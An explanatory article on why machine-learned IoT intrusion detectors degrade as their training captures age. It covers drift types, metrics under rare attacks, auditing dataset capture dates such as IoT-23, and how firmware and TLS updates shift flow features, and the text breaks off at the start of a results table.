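# Ageing training data in IoT intrusion detection: why learned detectors fall behind deployed networks, and how to measure the drift

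## What a learned intrusion detector is and how its data go out of date

A network intrusion detector is a program that monitors traffic and raises an alarm at signs of malicious activity. One long-established method is to match traffic against signatures, which are patterns that analysts have written for known attacks. A learned detector gets its rules from examples instead. Engineers record traffic, called the capture, and a training algorithm fits a model to it. The model then classifies new traffic. The data age is the time between the capture and the detector's use, and it grows every day the detector stays in service without new training.

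Ageing of training data is hard to avoid on the Internet of Things (IoT). An IoT device is a networked appliance such as a camera, plug, speaker or sensor, and its vendor, rather than its owner, usually controls its firmware. A firmware update can suddenly change the device's traffic. The device's cloud services and the attacks also change, while the model stays as it was when trained. Drift is any difference between the distribution of the training traffic and that of the current network traffic.

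### From a smart plug's packets to a verdict

Most smart home devices encrypt what they send, so a detector on the network can seldom read the messages, but it can still see packet lengths, directions and timing. In *PingPong*, Trimananda, Varmarken and colleagues (2019) switched a TP-Link smart plug on and off three times each and recorded the packets at the router. Each time the plug turned on, it exchanged two encrypted packets with a server on the Internet, 556 and 1,293 bytes long. Each time it turned off, the lengths were 557 and 1,294, so a one-byte difference in each packet distinguished the two commands.

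Detectors commonly work on flow records, which summarise such packets. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and have certain properties in common. Traditionally, these properties are the "5-tuple": source and destination address, source and destination port, and transport protocol. A metering program reads the packet headers, groups the packets by these five values and writes one record per flow, with measured quantities such as the total number of bytes.

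In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) exported IPFIX records from the traffic of 21 types of IoT device, including a TP-Link plug. They described each flow with 11 quantities measured in each direction, giving 22 numbers. The quantities include the packet and byte counts, the number of packets with at least 220 bytes of payload, the size of the largest payload, and the average and spread of the time between packets. These 22 numbers form the feature vector, which is all the model receives. If the TP-Link plug's traffic were processed this way, the on-command would add 1,849 bytes to the flow's totals and the off-command 1,851. In a connection that stays open and carries an hour of other messages, that two-byte difference would be undetectable in the totals.

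Azizi and colleagues' model is a random forest that combines the outputs of 100 decision trees into one. Each tree puts the vector through a series of comparisons, such as whether the largest incoming payload exceeds 1,000 bytes, until it reaches a label. Together the comparisons divide the space of possible vectors into regions with one label each, and the edges of these regions are the decision boundary. Here each label is a make and model of device, but in an intrusion detector it would be "benign", "malicious" or the name of an attack.

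### Two ways of training and two different tasks

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of every class of traffic it must tell apart, while an anomaly detector learns from benign traffic alone and flags whatever departs from it. In *N-BaIoT*, Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues (2018) built an anomaly detector for IoT botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that attackers control remotely. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of nine commercial devices. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. After training on benign traffic alone, it rebuilds benign traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. The input was 115 statistics of recent traffic, recomputed at each packet over five time windows from 100 milliseconds to one minute.

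The researchers used a second set of benign traffic to set the alarm threshold at the mean rebuilding error on that set plus one standard deviation. About 5 to 7% of single benign observations crossed this threshold, which was too many, so the detector raised an alarm only when most observations in a consecutive run crossed it. The researchers chose the shortest run that produced no false alarm on the second benign set. In the final test, the detector caught every attack that they launched with two families of botnet malware, Mirai and BASHLITE, and its average false-positive rate was 0.7%. The benign test traffic was later than the benign training traffic but came from the same collection in the same laboratory, so these figures don't show how well the detector would work after years of service.

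The same data can also train a supervised model. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the data, the malicious traffic divides into ten attacks, so a classifier can learn eleven classes, including benign traffic. The choice between a supervised classifier and an anomaly detector affects how the detector ages. A supervised classifier has no label for an attack missing from its capture and will often classify it as benign. An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks, but it depends heavily on the benign capture, because harmless new behaviour from the plug looks unfamiliar to it, just as an infection does. Meidan and colleagues saw a related effect without any ageing. Their highest false-positive rate came from a baby monitor with an intercom, motion and sound detection and several other sensors, even though it had supplied the most training data of the nine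 devices.

Device identification is a different task from intrusion detection, although both may start from the same flow records. Identification sorts traffic by the make and model of the device that produced it. Network operators use it to find vulnerable devices and apply the right policy to each, and Azizi and colleagues worked on this task. Intrusion detection looks for malicious traffic, which is rare and which attackers have reason to make look ordinary. A fall in an identification model's score is good evidence that the ordinary behaviour of devices has changed, but it does not measure how many attacks a detector would miss.

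### What the scores measure

A test on labelled traffic sorts a detector's verdicts into four counts. True positives (TP) are malicious flows that it flags and false negatives (FN) are malicious flows that it misses; false positives (FP) are benign flows that it flags and true negatives (TN) are benign flows that it lets pass. The usual scores follow from these counts:

- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious flows that the detector catches.
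- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real.
- The false-positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign flows that set off an alarm.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a class of ten flows weighs as much as a class of 100,000.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

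MCC ranges from −1, when every prediction is wrong, to +1, when every prediction is right, and random guessing scores 0 on average. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, prefer it to F1 because the F1 of a single class ignores true negatives and changes when the positive and negative labels are swapped.

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, as *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* (2024) explains. AUC depends neither on the threshold nor on how common attacks are, so it is convenient for comparing methods but less suitable for judging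 a running detector, which has one threshold. If drift raised the scores of all flows by the same amount, AUC would stay the same while false alarms multiplied.

The frequency of attacks matters a great deal in practice. Suppose a network carries 100,000 benign flows and 10 malicious ones in a day, and a detector catches 9 of the 10. The table shows the results at three false-positive rates. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct.

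| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 99.00% | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.3% | 99.90% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 47% | 99.99% | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector produces about a thousand false alarms alongside nine real ones. Accuracy does not reveal this problem. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 100,000 flows correctly, one more than the best detector in the table.

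Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, show that a good ROC curve can easily hide a large share of false alarms. With one malicious case per hundred benign ones, a detector with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% has an excellent ROC curve but produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. They recommend precision and recall for rare events, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) where a dataset contains an unrealistically large share of attacks.

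Real alarm queues are at least as lopsided. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed four years of network alerts from a security operations centre. Analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were related to true attacks. About 49% came from legitimate activity that had correctly matched a rule. These alerts did not come from a learned IoT detector, but such a detector would feed its alerts into a similar queue.

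The scores also have to come from the same threshold and test set. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a lower false-alarm rate can accompany either better detection or more missed attacks. An ageing detector that raises fewer alarms may have stopped recognising attacks.

### Four changes that can hurt a detector

Each flow has a feature vector x and a true label y. Their joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y|x), where P(x) is the distribution of feature vectors and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the features.

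Input drift is a change in P(x). For example, the plug's vendor might lengthen the status message, so that the server's reply grows from 1,293 bytes to 1,400. The plug is still harmless, but its flows now lie in a different part of the feature space.

A change in the mix of classes is a change in P(y) while each class still looks the same. If a botnet infects a few cameras in the invented network, malicious flows may rise from 10 a day to 1,000. At 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, precision then rises from 0.9% to 47%, although the detector treats every flow as before. Benchmark datasets often contain far more attacks than real networks do, so many laboratory scores overstate the precision a detector would have in use. A change of mix usually changes P(x) too, since one kind of traffic now makes up more of the total, so the two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart without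 labels.

Concept drift in the strict sense is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the correct label for the same features changes. Suppose a camera vendor's technicians log in to the cameras over Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, and the vendor later retires this service. A Telnet session of the same length and timing as last year's routine maintenance would now be an intrusion. APNIC's *Reliable IoT network traffic inference* (2025), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific Internet registry, illustrates a case in which the old classifier has become useless, yet the distributions before and after the change are equivalent when the labels are hidden, so no comparison of unlabelled traffic would reveal the change.

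Unseen classes are attacks or device types that the training data do not contain. For example, a detector trained on Mirai's floods and scans may meet malware that quietly relays other people's traffic through a smart speaker. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) tested intrusion detectors on an office and cloud dataset without IoT devices, and recall was zero for seven attack families absent from the training traffic. The random forest in that test flagged only 0.11% of benign flows, so monitoring false alarms would not have revealed the failure.

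Papers use these terms inconsistently, especially "concept drift". *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* explicitly uses it to cover input drift, a changed mix and unseen classes. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, separate a change in P(x) from a change in P(y|x), but count a new attack as the latter. Azizi and colleagues use "concept drift" to mean the gradual decline of the classifier's performance. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) reserves it for changes in the behaviours themselves, and calls a change in their frequency "data drift". Readers need to check which meaning each paper uses before comparing results, since a method that copes well with input drift may not help against a new attack.

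Data age differs from all of these because it gives the causes of drift time to act, whereas drift is the effect that one can measure in the traffic. Two captures of the same age can have drifted by very different amounts, depending on how many devices have received updates and how many services have moved. Drift can also appear without age, for example when someone installs a freshly trained detector on a different network.

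### Why an old detector may still work

A model that nobody updates makes new errors only where traffic drifts across its decision boundary or where the correct label changes. If a decision tree separates the plug from other devices at a payload of 1,000 bytes, a reply that grows from 1,293 to 1,400 bytes stays on the plug's side of the split, but one that shrinks to 950 bytes crosses it.

The APNIC post shows both outcomes in a device-identification test, which trained 100 decision trees on traffic from September 2019 to August 2020 and applied them to later flows from four IoT devices, up to December 2023. The feature that mattered most to the model was the largest payload in a flow. For one device, this size changed in late 2022 and overlapped the region the model had assigned to another device. Accuracy for the first device fell, then recovered in October 2023 as its traffic moved back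 towards its old distribution. For another device, the payload size also moved far from the training data, but it stayed inside the device's own region and accuracy did not suffer. The test covers only four devices and one kind of connection, so it does not show how often each outcome occurs. Longer measurements on more devices have found both.

Intrusion detection tolerates less drift than identification does. If 1% of benign flows drift across the boundary, an identification model loses about one point of recall, and its operators may not notice. On the invented day of 100,000 benign flows, the same 1% adds a thousand false alarms to an intrusion detector's output. Zha and colleagues describe shifts in benign traffic, even subtle ones, as a frequent source of sharp rises in false positives in deployed systems.

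## Checking how old a dataset is and what it leaves out

A detector's training data are as old as the traffic in them, and that age can be hard to find. A dataset's name, publication date or download page can suggest a later year than the one in which researchers recorded the packets. An audit in six steps gives a more reliable answer:

1. Find the dates of the oldest and newest packets, from the files themselves if possible.
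2. Date the attack tools separately, because researchers often run malware that is already old.
3. Look for the firmware version of every device and the operating system of every other machine.
4. Count the flows from each date and each device, since a few hours of recording can supply most of a dataset.
5. Check that the timestamps are right and that the rows are still in the order of capture.
6. List the devices, attacks and ordinary activities on the network to be protected that the dataset lacks.

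### Five dates to keep apart

A dataset and the detector trained on it have five dates: the capture, the release of the attack tools, the release of the machines' firmware and operating systems, the publication of the dataset, and the training of the detector. Only the capture date gives the data's age. The tools and firmware cannot be newer than the capture but may be years older. The training date is the least useful for judging age, because a model trained last week on traffic from 2018 has learned how devices behaved in 2018.

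Published overviews often mix publication and collection dates. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) lists the IoT dataset TON_IoT under 2020 and Edge-IIoTset under 2022, which appear to be publication years. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, gives their collection years, 2019 for TON_IoT and 2021 for Edge-IIoTset. The year in a dataset's name can also mislead. The same survey dates the traffic in both IoTID20 and WUSTL-IIoT-2021 to 2019. VHS-22 contains even older traffic, replayed from five earlier sources, some of it from 2004, with the timestamps reset to 1 January 2022.

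Second-hand dates can also be wrong. *HyperIDS* dates the proposal of Bot-IoT to 2017 and the construction of TON_IoT to 2018, each a year before the capture date that Goldschmidt and Chudá give. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning based Intrusion Detection in Realistic IoT Networks* (2026) dates the KDD-99 benchmark to 1990, but its traffic is from 1998.

### The widely used datasets

The table covers seven IoT intrusion detection datasets. The capture years and recording times come from Goldschmidt and Chudá, who downloaded the datasets and measured recording time from the files where they could, leaving out any gap longer than 1% of the total time span. The device details for MedBIoT, Edge-IIoTset and CICIoT2023 come from *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026), those for TON_IoT from *TL-CRANN*, and those for Bot-IoT from *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence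 in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*.

| Dataset | Capture | Devices | Attacks | Timestamps | Firmware versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BaIoT | 2018, duration unknown | 9 commercial devices | 10, from Mirai and BASHLITE | None; computed features only | Not surveyed |
| Bot-IoT | 2018, 20 days | 5 simulated devices | 10, including floods, scans, data theft and keylogging | In packet files | None; no real devices |
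| IoT-23 | 2018–2019, 21 days | Infected Raspberry Pi computers; 3 real smart-home devices | Mirai, Torii, Hajime, Gafgyt and others | In packet files and flow records | Not listed |
| TON_IoT | 2019, 6.5 days | Testbed of home appliances, weather sensors and industrial controllers | 9, including ransomware, backdoors and injection | In packet files; row order of the curated file uncertain | Not surveyed |
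| MedBIoT | 2019, 10 days | 83 physical and emulated devices | Spread of Mirai, BASHLITE and Torii | In packet files | Not surveyed |
| Edge-IIoTset | 2021, 2 days | 13 real sensors | 14, including floods, scans and password guessing | In packet files | Not surveyed |
| CICIoT2023 | 2022–2023, 6.5 months | 105 real devices | 33, in 7 categories | In packet files | Not surveyed |

"Not surveyed" means that the survey doesn't answer the question. Goldschmidt and Chudá compared the datasets on 13 properties, none of which concerns firmware or operating systems, so users have to look for versions in each dataset's own documentation.

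The survey also stops at datasets published by 2023, so it omits CICIoMT2024, Gotham2025 and EmuIoT-VT. Gotham2025 is meant to support research on large IoT networks. *Emulation-Based Dataset EmuIoT-VT for NIDS in IoT Systems* indicates by its title that EmuIoT-VT consists of emulated traffic. Anyone training on these three should take the capture dates from the packet files, not the dataset names.

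### How much research still uses old traffic

In October 2026, Al-Matarneh and Al-Hameli reviewed 118 studies of IoT intrusion detection in *Optimization-driven machine learning intrusion detection systems for resource-constrained internet of things challenges* and named overreliance on outdated datasets as one of the main gaps in the field. Nine entries in their comparison of methods list a benchmark, and five of those list only general network datasets with no IoT focus. Two of the five used NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of KDD-99 whose traffic dates from 1998.

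Citation counts are another rough measure. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* lists 789 citations for Edge-IIoTset, 723 for TON_IoT, 610 for CICIoT2023 and 270 for Bot-IoT. The counts reflect attention more than use, since many people who cite a dataset never train on it. Bot-IoT has the fewest of the four, but *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* describes it as still among the most popular large datasets in its field.

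Even new benchmarks are built from traffic that is several years old. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) combines several datasets to test whether botnet detectors work across networks, and its most recent traffic, from CICIoT2023, is at least 2.9 years old as of December 2026. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that fixed datasets are useful because researchers can compare two detectors fairly only on the same data. But a high score on an old benchmark shows how a detector ranks against others, and is little evidence of how it would do on current traffic.

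### A worked audit: IoT-23

The IoT-23 dataset contains 23 captures from a laboratory at the Czech Technical University in Prague (Garcia, Parmisano and Erquiaga, 2020, *Aposemat IoT-23*). For 20 of them, the researchers ran malware on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer. The other three contain normal traffic from a Philips Hue lamp, an Amazon Echo speaker and a Somfy door lock.

The Stratosphere Laboratory, which made the dataset, lists a start date for each capture in its table for the dataset's unfinished second version. Ages in the table below are as of 1 December 2026.

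| Event | Date | Age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Published analysis of the Hajime malware | 16 October 2016 | 10.1 |
| First malware capture (Hide and Seek) | 9 May 2018 | 8.6 |
| Amazon Echo capture | 21 September 2018 | 8.2 |
| Capture that contains the median flow | 9 January 2019 | 7.9 |
| First Somfy door lock capture | 3 July 2019 | 7.4 |
| Last malware capture (Gafgyt) | 20 September 2019 | 7.2 |
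| Publication of version 1 | 20 January 2020 | 6.9 |

The data age is therefore between 7.2 and 8.6 years. Using the publication date would understate it by up to 1.7 years, and using the training date would hide it altogether, because Lyon, Saeedizade and Sengupta (2026) trained new models on this dataset in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for IoT Malware Detection under Data Scarcity*.

The attacks in a dataset can be older than the recordings. *IoT-23 In Depth* (Ubiedo, 2020) analyses the Hajime capture of July 2018 and cites an October 2016 report on the same malware, so Hajime had been known for 21 months when the laboratory ran it. The capture can still be useful, because old malware can stay active for years, but 2018 is the date of the recording and doesn't indicate the state of attackers' tools in that year.

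The range 2018 to 2019 also suggests more coverage than the dataset has. The first and last malware captures are about 500 days apart, but the recordings add up to roughly 21 days. The Stratosphere Laboratory's *IoT 23 Dataset*, the listing for version 1, lists about 325 million flows. Of these, 219 million, or two thirds, come from eight captures that began in one laboratory between 20 December 2018 and 10 January 2019.

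The benign traffic has a more serious gap, because only about one benign flow in 15,600 came from a real consumer device. The three real smart-home devices supplied 1,983 flows in total, while the 20 malware captures contain another 30.9 million flows labelled "benign". Most of these are doubtful examples of normal behaviour. Two Mirai captures hold 93% of all the benign flows, and in one of them a single Raspberry Pi produced 20.6 million in little over an hour, or about 5,000 per second. The Philips Hue lamp, by contrast, produced 461 flows in about a day.

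The labelling method may explain this. An analyst studied each capture and wrote rules, and a program then labelled every flow that matched a rule as malicious. Flows that match no rule seem to be labelled benign, so the 20.6 million may include many attack flows that the rules missed. A detector trained on these flows could learn to treat attack traffic as normal, and newer data labelled the same way would have the same fault.

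The two versions of the documentation also disagree about the door lock capture. Version 1 lists it as 1.4 hours long with 8,276 packets. Version 2 lists a capture with the same name as 23.99 hours long with 11.5 million packets, although the lock's other full days have about 120,000 packets each. The file size listed in version 2, 0.897 GB, is exactly the same as that of a Mirai capture also numbered 7-1, so somebody may have mixed up the two entries.

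### What the recordings leave out

Firmware history is the most important gap for a study of ageing. Andrews, Oikonomou and colleagues (2025) found, in *IoT Firmware Version Identification Using Transfer Learning with Twin Neural Networks*, that the public device-identification datasets they examined document neither the firmware version each device ran at the start nor any later change. IoT-23, an intrusion-detection dataset, has a similar gap. Its documentation gives three cryptographic hashes for a malware file, which identify the exact program, but Ubiedo describes the machine that ran it only as "Raspbian OS". The laboratory's table lists the Echo, the lamp and the lock without firmware versions.

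Without the software version, a later comparison is hard to interpret. Suppose an operator records an Echo in 2026 and finds that its flows differ from those of 2018. An update could be the cause, but so could a different household or a different cloud server, and the operator cannot tell which from the dataset. The capture date cannot replace the version, because owners often don't update their devices. Andrews and colleagues cite a white paper's finding that over 80,000 Hikvision cameras reachable from the Internet still lacked an important patch a year after its release. An old capture may describe such cameras better than a new one would.

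Researchers also cannot reliably recover the firmware versions from the traffic. Andrews and colleagues recorded traffic from 12 devices for 11 days across several firmware versions and trained a neural network to compare it. The best model recognised 84.38% of version changes, and some updates produced no visible difference. The study examined only 12 devices and did not test attacks, so the figure may not carry over to other homes.

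Several other datasets also contain little normal activity. Bot-IoT has more than 72 million records, but *Emulation-Based Dataset EmuIoT-VT for NIDS in IoT Systems* reports that only 9,543 are benign, about one in 7,500. These benign records came from programs imitating a weather station, a refrigerator, lights, a garage door and a thermostat, not from real appliances. Such data can train a model to recognize flood attacks, but they are a poor basis for estimating false alarms in a home.

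Goldschmidt and Chudá also cite an estimate that public datasets cover only 33% of known attacks. MedBIoT records how botnets spread but not the attacks they carry out afterwards. Carnier, Lahesoo and Fukuda (2025), in *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift*, blame overly uniform traffic on small testbeds, simple network layouts and repetitive behaviour. In their preliminary tests on single datasets, models recognised attacks they had not trained on, which the researchers attributed to the uniform data rather than the models' ability. A uniform dataset can thus make a detector look more resistant to change than it is.

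### Faults in timestamps and row order

A program can misread a dataset's capture dates when loading the files, even if the documentation gives them correctly. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* reports such a case in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, an office and cloud dataset without IoT devices. The dates in its files have the day before the month, and reading them month first reduces the ten capture days to two, which corrupts any split by time.

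The likely cause is that the program reads day-first dates as month-first. It cannot read 14/02/2018 this way, because there is no fourteenth month, and many programs replace an unreadable date with a blank. Only dates whose day is 12 or lower are kept, with day and month swapped, so the consecutive days 01/03/2018 and 02/03/2018 become 3 January and 3 February. The program may not report an error. The quickest check is to count the distinct days after loading and compare the result with the documentation.

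Many people obtain TON_IoT as a curated file, and Biswas (2026) warns in *Input-Layer Starvation* that its rows may not be in the order they were captured. Biswas used this file and split the data by row order within each class, but acknowledges that this is weaker than a true division by time. The packet files have timestamps, so a user can compute new flow records from them in the right order. The new features may not match the published ones, however. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that dataset makers rarely publish the code and settings with which they extracted and labelled their features.

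N-BaIoT contains only computed statistics without times, so the data don't show when the traffic was captured. Goldschmidt and Chudá could not infer its duration from either the data or the documentation. In other datasets, they found wrong timestamps, packets out of order and gaps that the documentation doesn't mention.

Correct timestamps can also mislead if a model receives them as input. Lyon and colleagues used the times in IoT-23 to divide the data by month, which is sound, but they also gave their models the hour and day of the week as features. Laboratory researchers decide when each piece of malware runs, so these features partly reflect their work schedule. One capture on Wednesday 9 January 2019 supplied 73.6 million flows, over a fifth of IoT-23, in less than eight hours. A model may learn to associate that time of the week with attacks, which is of no use on another network.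 It is safer to keep the timestamps for sorting and leave them out of the feature vector.

### What a new capture should record

Most of these faults are cheap to prevent during recording and hard or impossible to repair later. The people who make a new capture should record:

- The start and end of every recording in universal time, with the year first in each date, and a list of all gaps.
- The make, model and firmware version of every device on the first day, and the date and new version of every update.
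- The exact operating system version of every computer, including those that launch attacks.
- The hash or version of each attack tool, the date of its first known appearance, and the times at which each attack started and stopped.
- The original packets, along with the program, version and settings that turned them into flow records.
- A capture name, device name and timestamp on every row, including the rows of any reduced or curated file.
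- The labelling rules and their date, with a separate label for flows that no rule covers.
- What people did with the devices during the benign recordings, and for how long.
- The network layout and the point at which the recording took place.
- A version number for the dataset and a list of what changed between versions.

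## Listing what has changed since the capture: firmware, operating systems, services and attacks

The capture date gives the age of the training data, but not what has changed on the network since. A detector trained on traffic from 2019 may now run on a network of cameras that have never received an update, or of speakers whose vendor has replaced most of their software. Anyone who maintains a detector needs a list of these changes and the flow-record features each is likely to affect. The table lists both, along with where to look for the date of each change.

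| Change | Features likely to move | Where to find the date |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware or library update | Packet sizes, size of the opening message, interval between keep-alive messages | Vendor's release notes; version number in the device's app |
| New operating-system defaults | Timing of the first packets, counts of DNS queries | Operating system's release notes; update logs |
| Moved cloud service | Destination addresses, time between packets | DNS logs |
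| New device model | Potentially all of them | Router's list of connected devices |
| Changed use | Byte and packet counts, time of day | The people who use the device |
| New attack tool | Packet rates, destinations, ratio of bytes in to bytes out | Warnings from security agencies |

Most measurements in this section come from studies of device traffic or device identification. None of the firmware-update studies counted the attacks an intrusion detector missed after an update, so they are evidence of which features change, but not of how much protection a network loses.

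### Firmware and library updates

A device's firmware includes the vendor's program and a set of libraries. One library usually encrypts the device's connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind HTTPS. To open a connection, the device sends the server a list of the cipher suites (combinations of encryption algorithms) it supports, and the server chooses one. Replacing the library can change the TLS version, the cipher suites offered and the size of every later packet.

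*Unveiling Behavioral Transparency of Protocols Communicated by IoT Networked Assets (Full Version)* (2024) examined ten IoT devices, and every one offered at least one weak or insecure cipher suite. A Triby speaker sent two different lists, one with 66 suites and one with 80. Each suite takes two bytes, so the longer list adds 28 bytes to the opening message. Azizi and colleagues used the size of the first non-empty packet as a feature, so removing old suites would change that feature. Vendors have had reason to remove them since 2021, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets Internet standards, deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1. Five of the seven datasets in the previous section's table predate that decision.

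Home devices have been slow to follow the standards. *IoT Inspector* (Huang, Apthorpe and colleagues, 2019) analysed traffic that volunteers recorded at home in April and May 2019. Devices from 46 of 53 vendors used TLS, but several popular vendors still used outdated versions or offered insecure cipher suites. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2025) recorded 77 devices sold in China in 2024 and 2025. TLS 1.2 appeared in traffic from 62 of them, but TLS 1.3, published in 2018, appeared in traffic from only five. The two studies cover different countries and products, so together they do not show a trend.

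An individual device can change much faster than the market. Jin and colleagues found firmware updates for ten of their test devices and recorded each device's traffic before and after updating, using the same procedure. Most used TLS 1.2 before the update and added TLS 1.3 after it. Three moved from the manufacturer's own protocol to TLS 1.2, and one camera stopped using SSL, the obsolete predecessor of TLS. The encrypted share of a TP-Link camera's traffic rose from 65.75% to 72.56%. Jin and colleagues did not test a detector on this traffic.

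An update can also change packet timing without changing packet sizes. In *IoT Behavioral Monitoring via Network Traffic Analysis*, Sivanathan (2019) monitored a Dropcam camera that went offline on 5 December 2016 and returned on 25 December. It still sent 156-byte packets to its server and received 66-byte packets, but outgoing traffic on that connection fell from 1,896 to 1,120 bits per second and incoming traffic from 584 to 424. Sivanathan attributed the change to an automatic firmware upgrade when the camera restarted. A detector that used only packet sizes would have missed the change, while one that used the average time between packets might have raised an alarm.

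In the same thesis, Sivanathan trained a random forest to identify 17 types of IoT device from traffic recorded between October and December 2016, then tested it on the next three months. An HP printer was offline for about a month and came back on 11 February 2017. From then on, the model mostly identified it as a Belkin switch, with consistently low confidence. Over the whole test, it mislabelled 39.8% of the printer's examples this way. Packet inspection suggested that a legitimate firmware upgrade was the cause. After Sivanathan added traffic from 12 to 25 February to the training set, the model correctly identified 97.7% of the printer's examples.

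A Philips Hue bulb on the same network also changed, but an operator who watched only the model's labels would have missed it. The model still labelled the bulb correctly 94% of the time, but from 15 February its average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.50. Sivanathan judged this change legitimate too, but did not name a cause.

Updates rarely reach all devices at once. Prakash, Xie and Huang (2022), in *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices*, studied 4,562 homes between April 2019 and October 2021. They read the names and versions of four common software components from unencrypted web requests, in which a program usually identifies itself. Of the 23,837 devices covered, 359 appeared to be IoT devices, and none of these reported the latest version of its component. Vendors rolled updates out in stages, and the updates often contained components that were already old. The reported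 versions may not always be accurate, and the data do not distinguish slow vendors from owners who didn't install updates.

Staged updates can make two units of the same camera behave differently for months. *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices* (2022) found no common design in how devices fetch new firmware, so a large download from an unfamiliar server may be routine for one device and suspicious for another.

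### A threshold that a library update crosses

An invented example shows how such a change becomes an error. Suppose a smart plug sends its server a 100-byte status message every minute over a connection that stays open for days. The program that writes flow records closes one every 30 minutes, so most records contain no opening message. The size of an encrypted status message depends on the TLS settings:

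- With TLS 1.2 and an older suite (AES-CBC with SHA-1), the library adds a 20-byte authentication code and pads the result to 128 bytes. It then adds 16 bytes of random data and a 5-byte header, for a total of 149 bytes.
- With TLS 1.3 and a current suite (AES-GCM), the library adds one byte for the message type, a 16-byte authentication tag and a 5-byte header, for a total of 122 bytes.

The plug used TLS 1.2 when engineers recorded the training traffic. The capture also contained a bot that sent 131-byte check-in messages to its controller. The training algorithm set a threshold of 140 bytes, halfway between the bot's message size and the plug's. Among long connections with small, regular messages, the decision tree classifies a flow as malicious if its largest outgoing payload is 140 bytes or less. This rule makes no errors on the capture.

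The vendor then replaces the TLS library, which shrinks the plug's messages from 149 bytes to 122. Every flow record from an updated plug now falls on the malicious side, although the plug still reports the same status to the same server. A network with 100 of these plugs produces 4,800 such records a day. In the earlier example of 100,000 benign flows and 10 malicious ones, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raised 100 false alarms a day. It would now raise about 4,900, and its precision would fall from 8.3% to 0.2%. Its recall would not change, because the bot's messages are still 131 bytes long.

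If the vendor updates a tenth of the plugs each week, the daily number of false alarms rises by about 480 each week for ten weeks. A graph of the totals would look like gradual ageing, although each plug changed in a single step. During those weeks the bot's messages lie between the two benign sizes, so a retrained tree would need two thresholds, one on each side of 131 bytes.

A plug with 160-byte status messages would stay above the threshold after the same update, at 182 bytes. So a move to TLS 1.3 in the release notes is a good reason to test a detector, but it does not show whether the detector will fail.

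### An experiment with 12 devices and several firmware versions

The 11-day experiment by Andrews and colleagues shows how much of a firmware change is visible in traffic. The researchers used 12 devices in a laboratory made to resemble a smart home, and tried to recognise a change of version, not to detect attacks. They divided each device's traffic from midnight to 06:00, when they expected no user interaction, into overlapping 15-minute windows, which gave up to 30 windows a day per device.

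The researchers turned each window into a greyscale image with 13 rows for protocols such as TCP, TLS and DNS, and 53 columns for statistics such as packet counts, packet sizes, time between packets and port numbers. They then trained a twin neural network, in which two identical networks with the same weights each process one image. The output is a score near 0 if the images appear to come from the same device and near 1 if they appear to come from different devices. Each training pair matched an image from day 1 with one from day 2, from either the same device or another one. The network was therefore trained to tell devices apart, with no examples of version changes.

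For the test, the researchers compared day 1 with days 4 to 7, when the firmware was unchanged, and with days 8 to 11, when the devices ran a different version. A fixed threshold of 0.5 on the average score missed most updates, because an updated device still resembled itself more than it resembled any other device. The researchers therefore used Hedges' g, which measures how far two averages lie apart relative to the spread of the data:

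g = J · (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / s

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average scores of the day under test and the reference day, s is their pooled standard deviation, and J corrects for small samples. The researchers counted g above 0.5 as a change of version. They trained the network ten times because the choice of training pairs was partly random.

| Method | Unchanged version, correct | Changed version, correct |
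|---|---|---|
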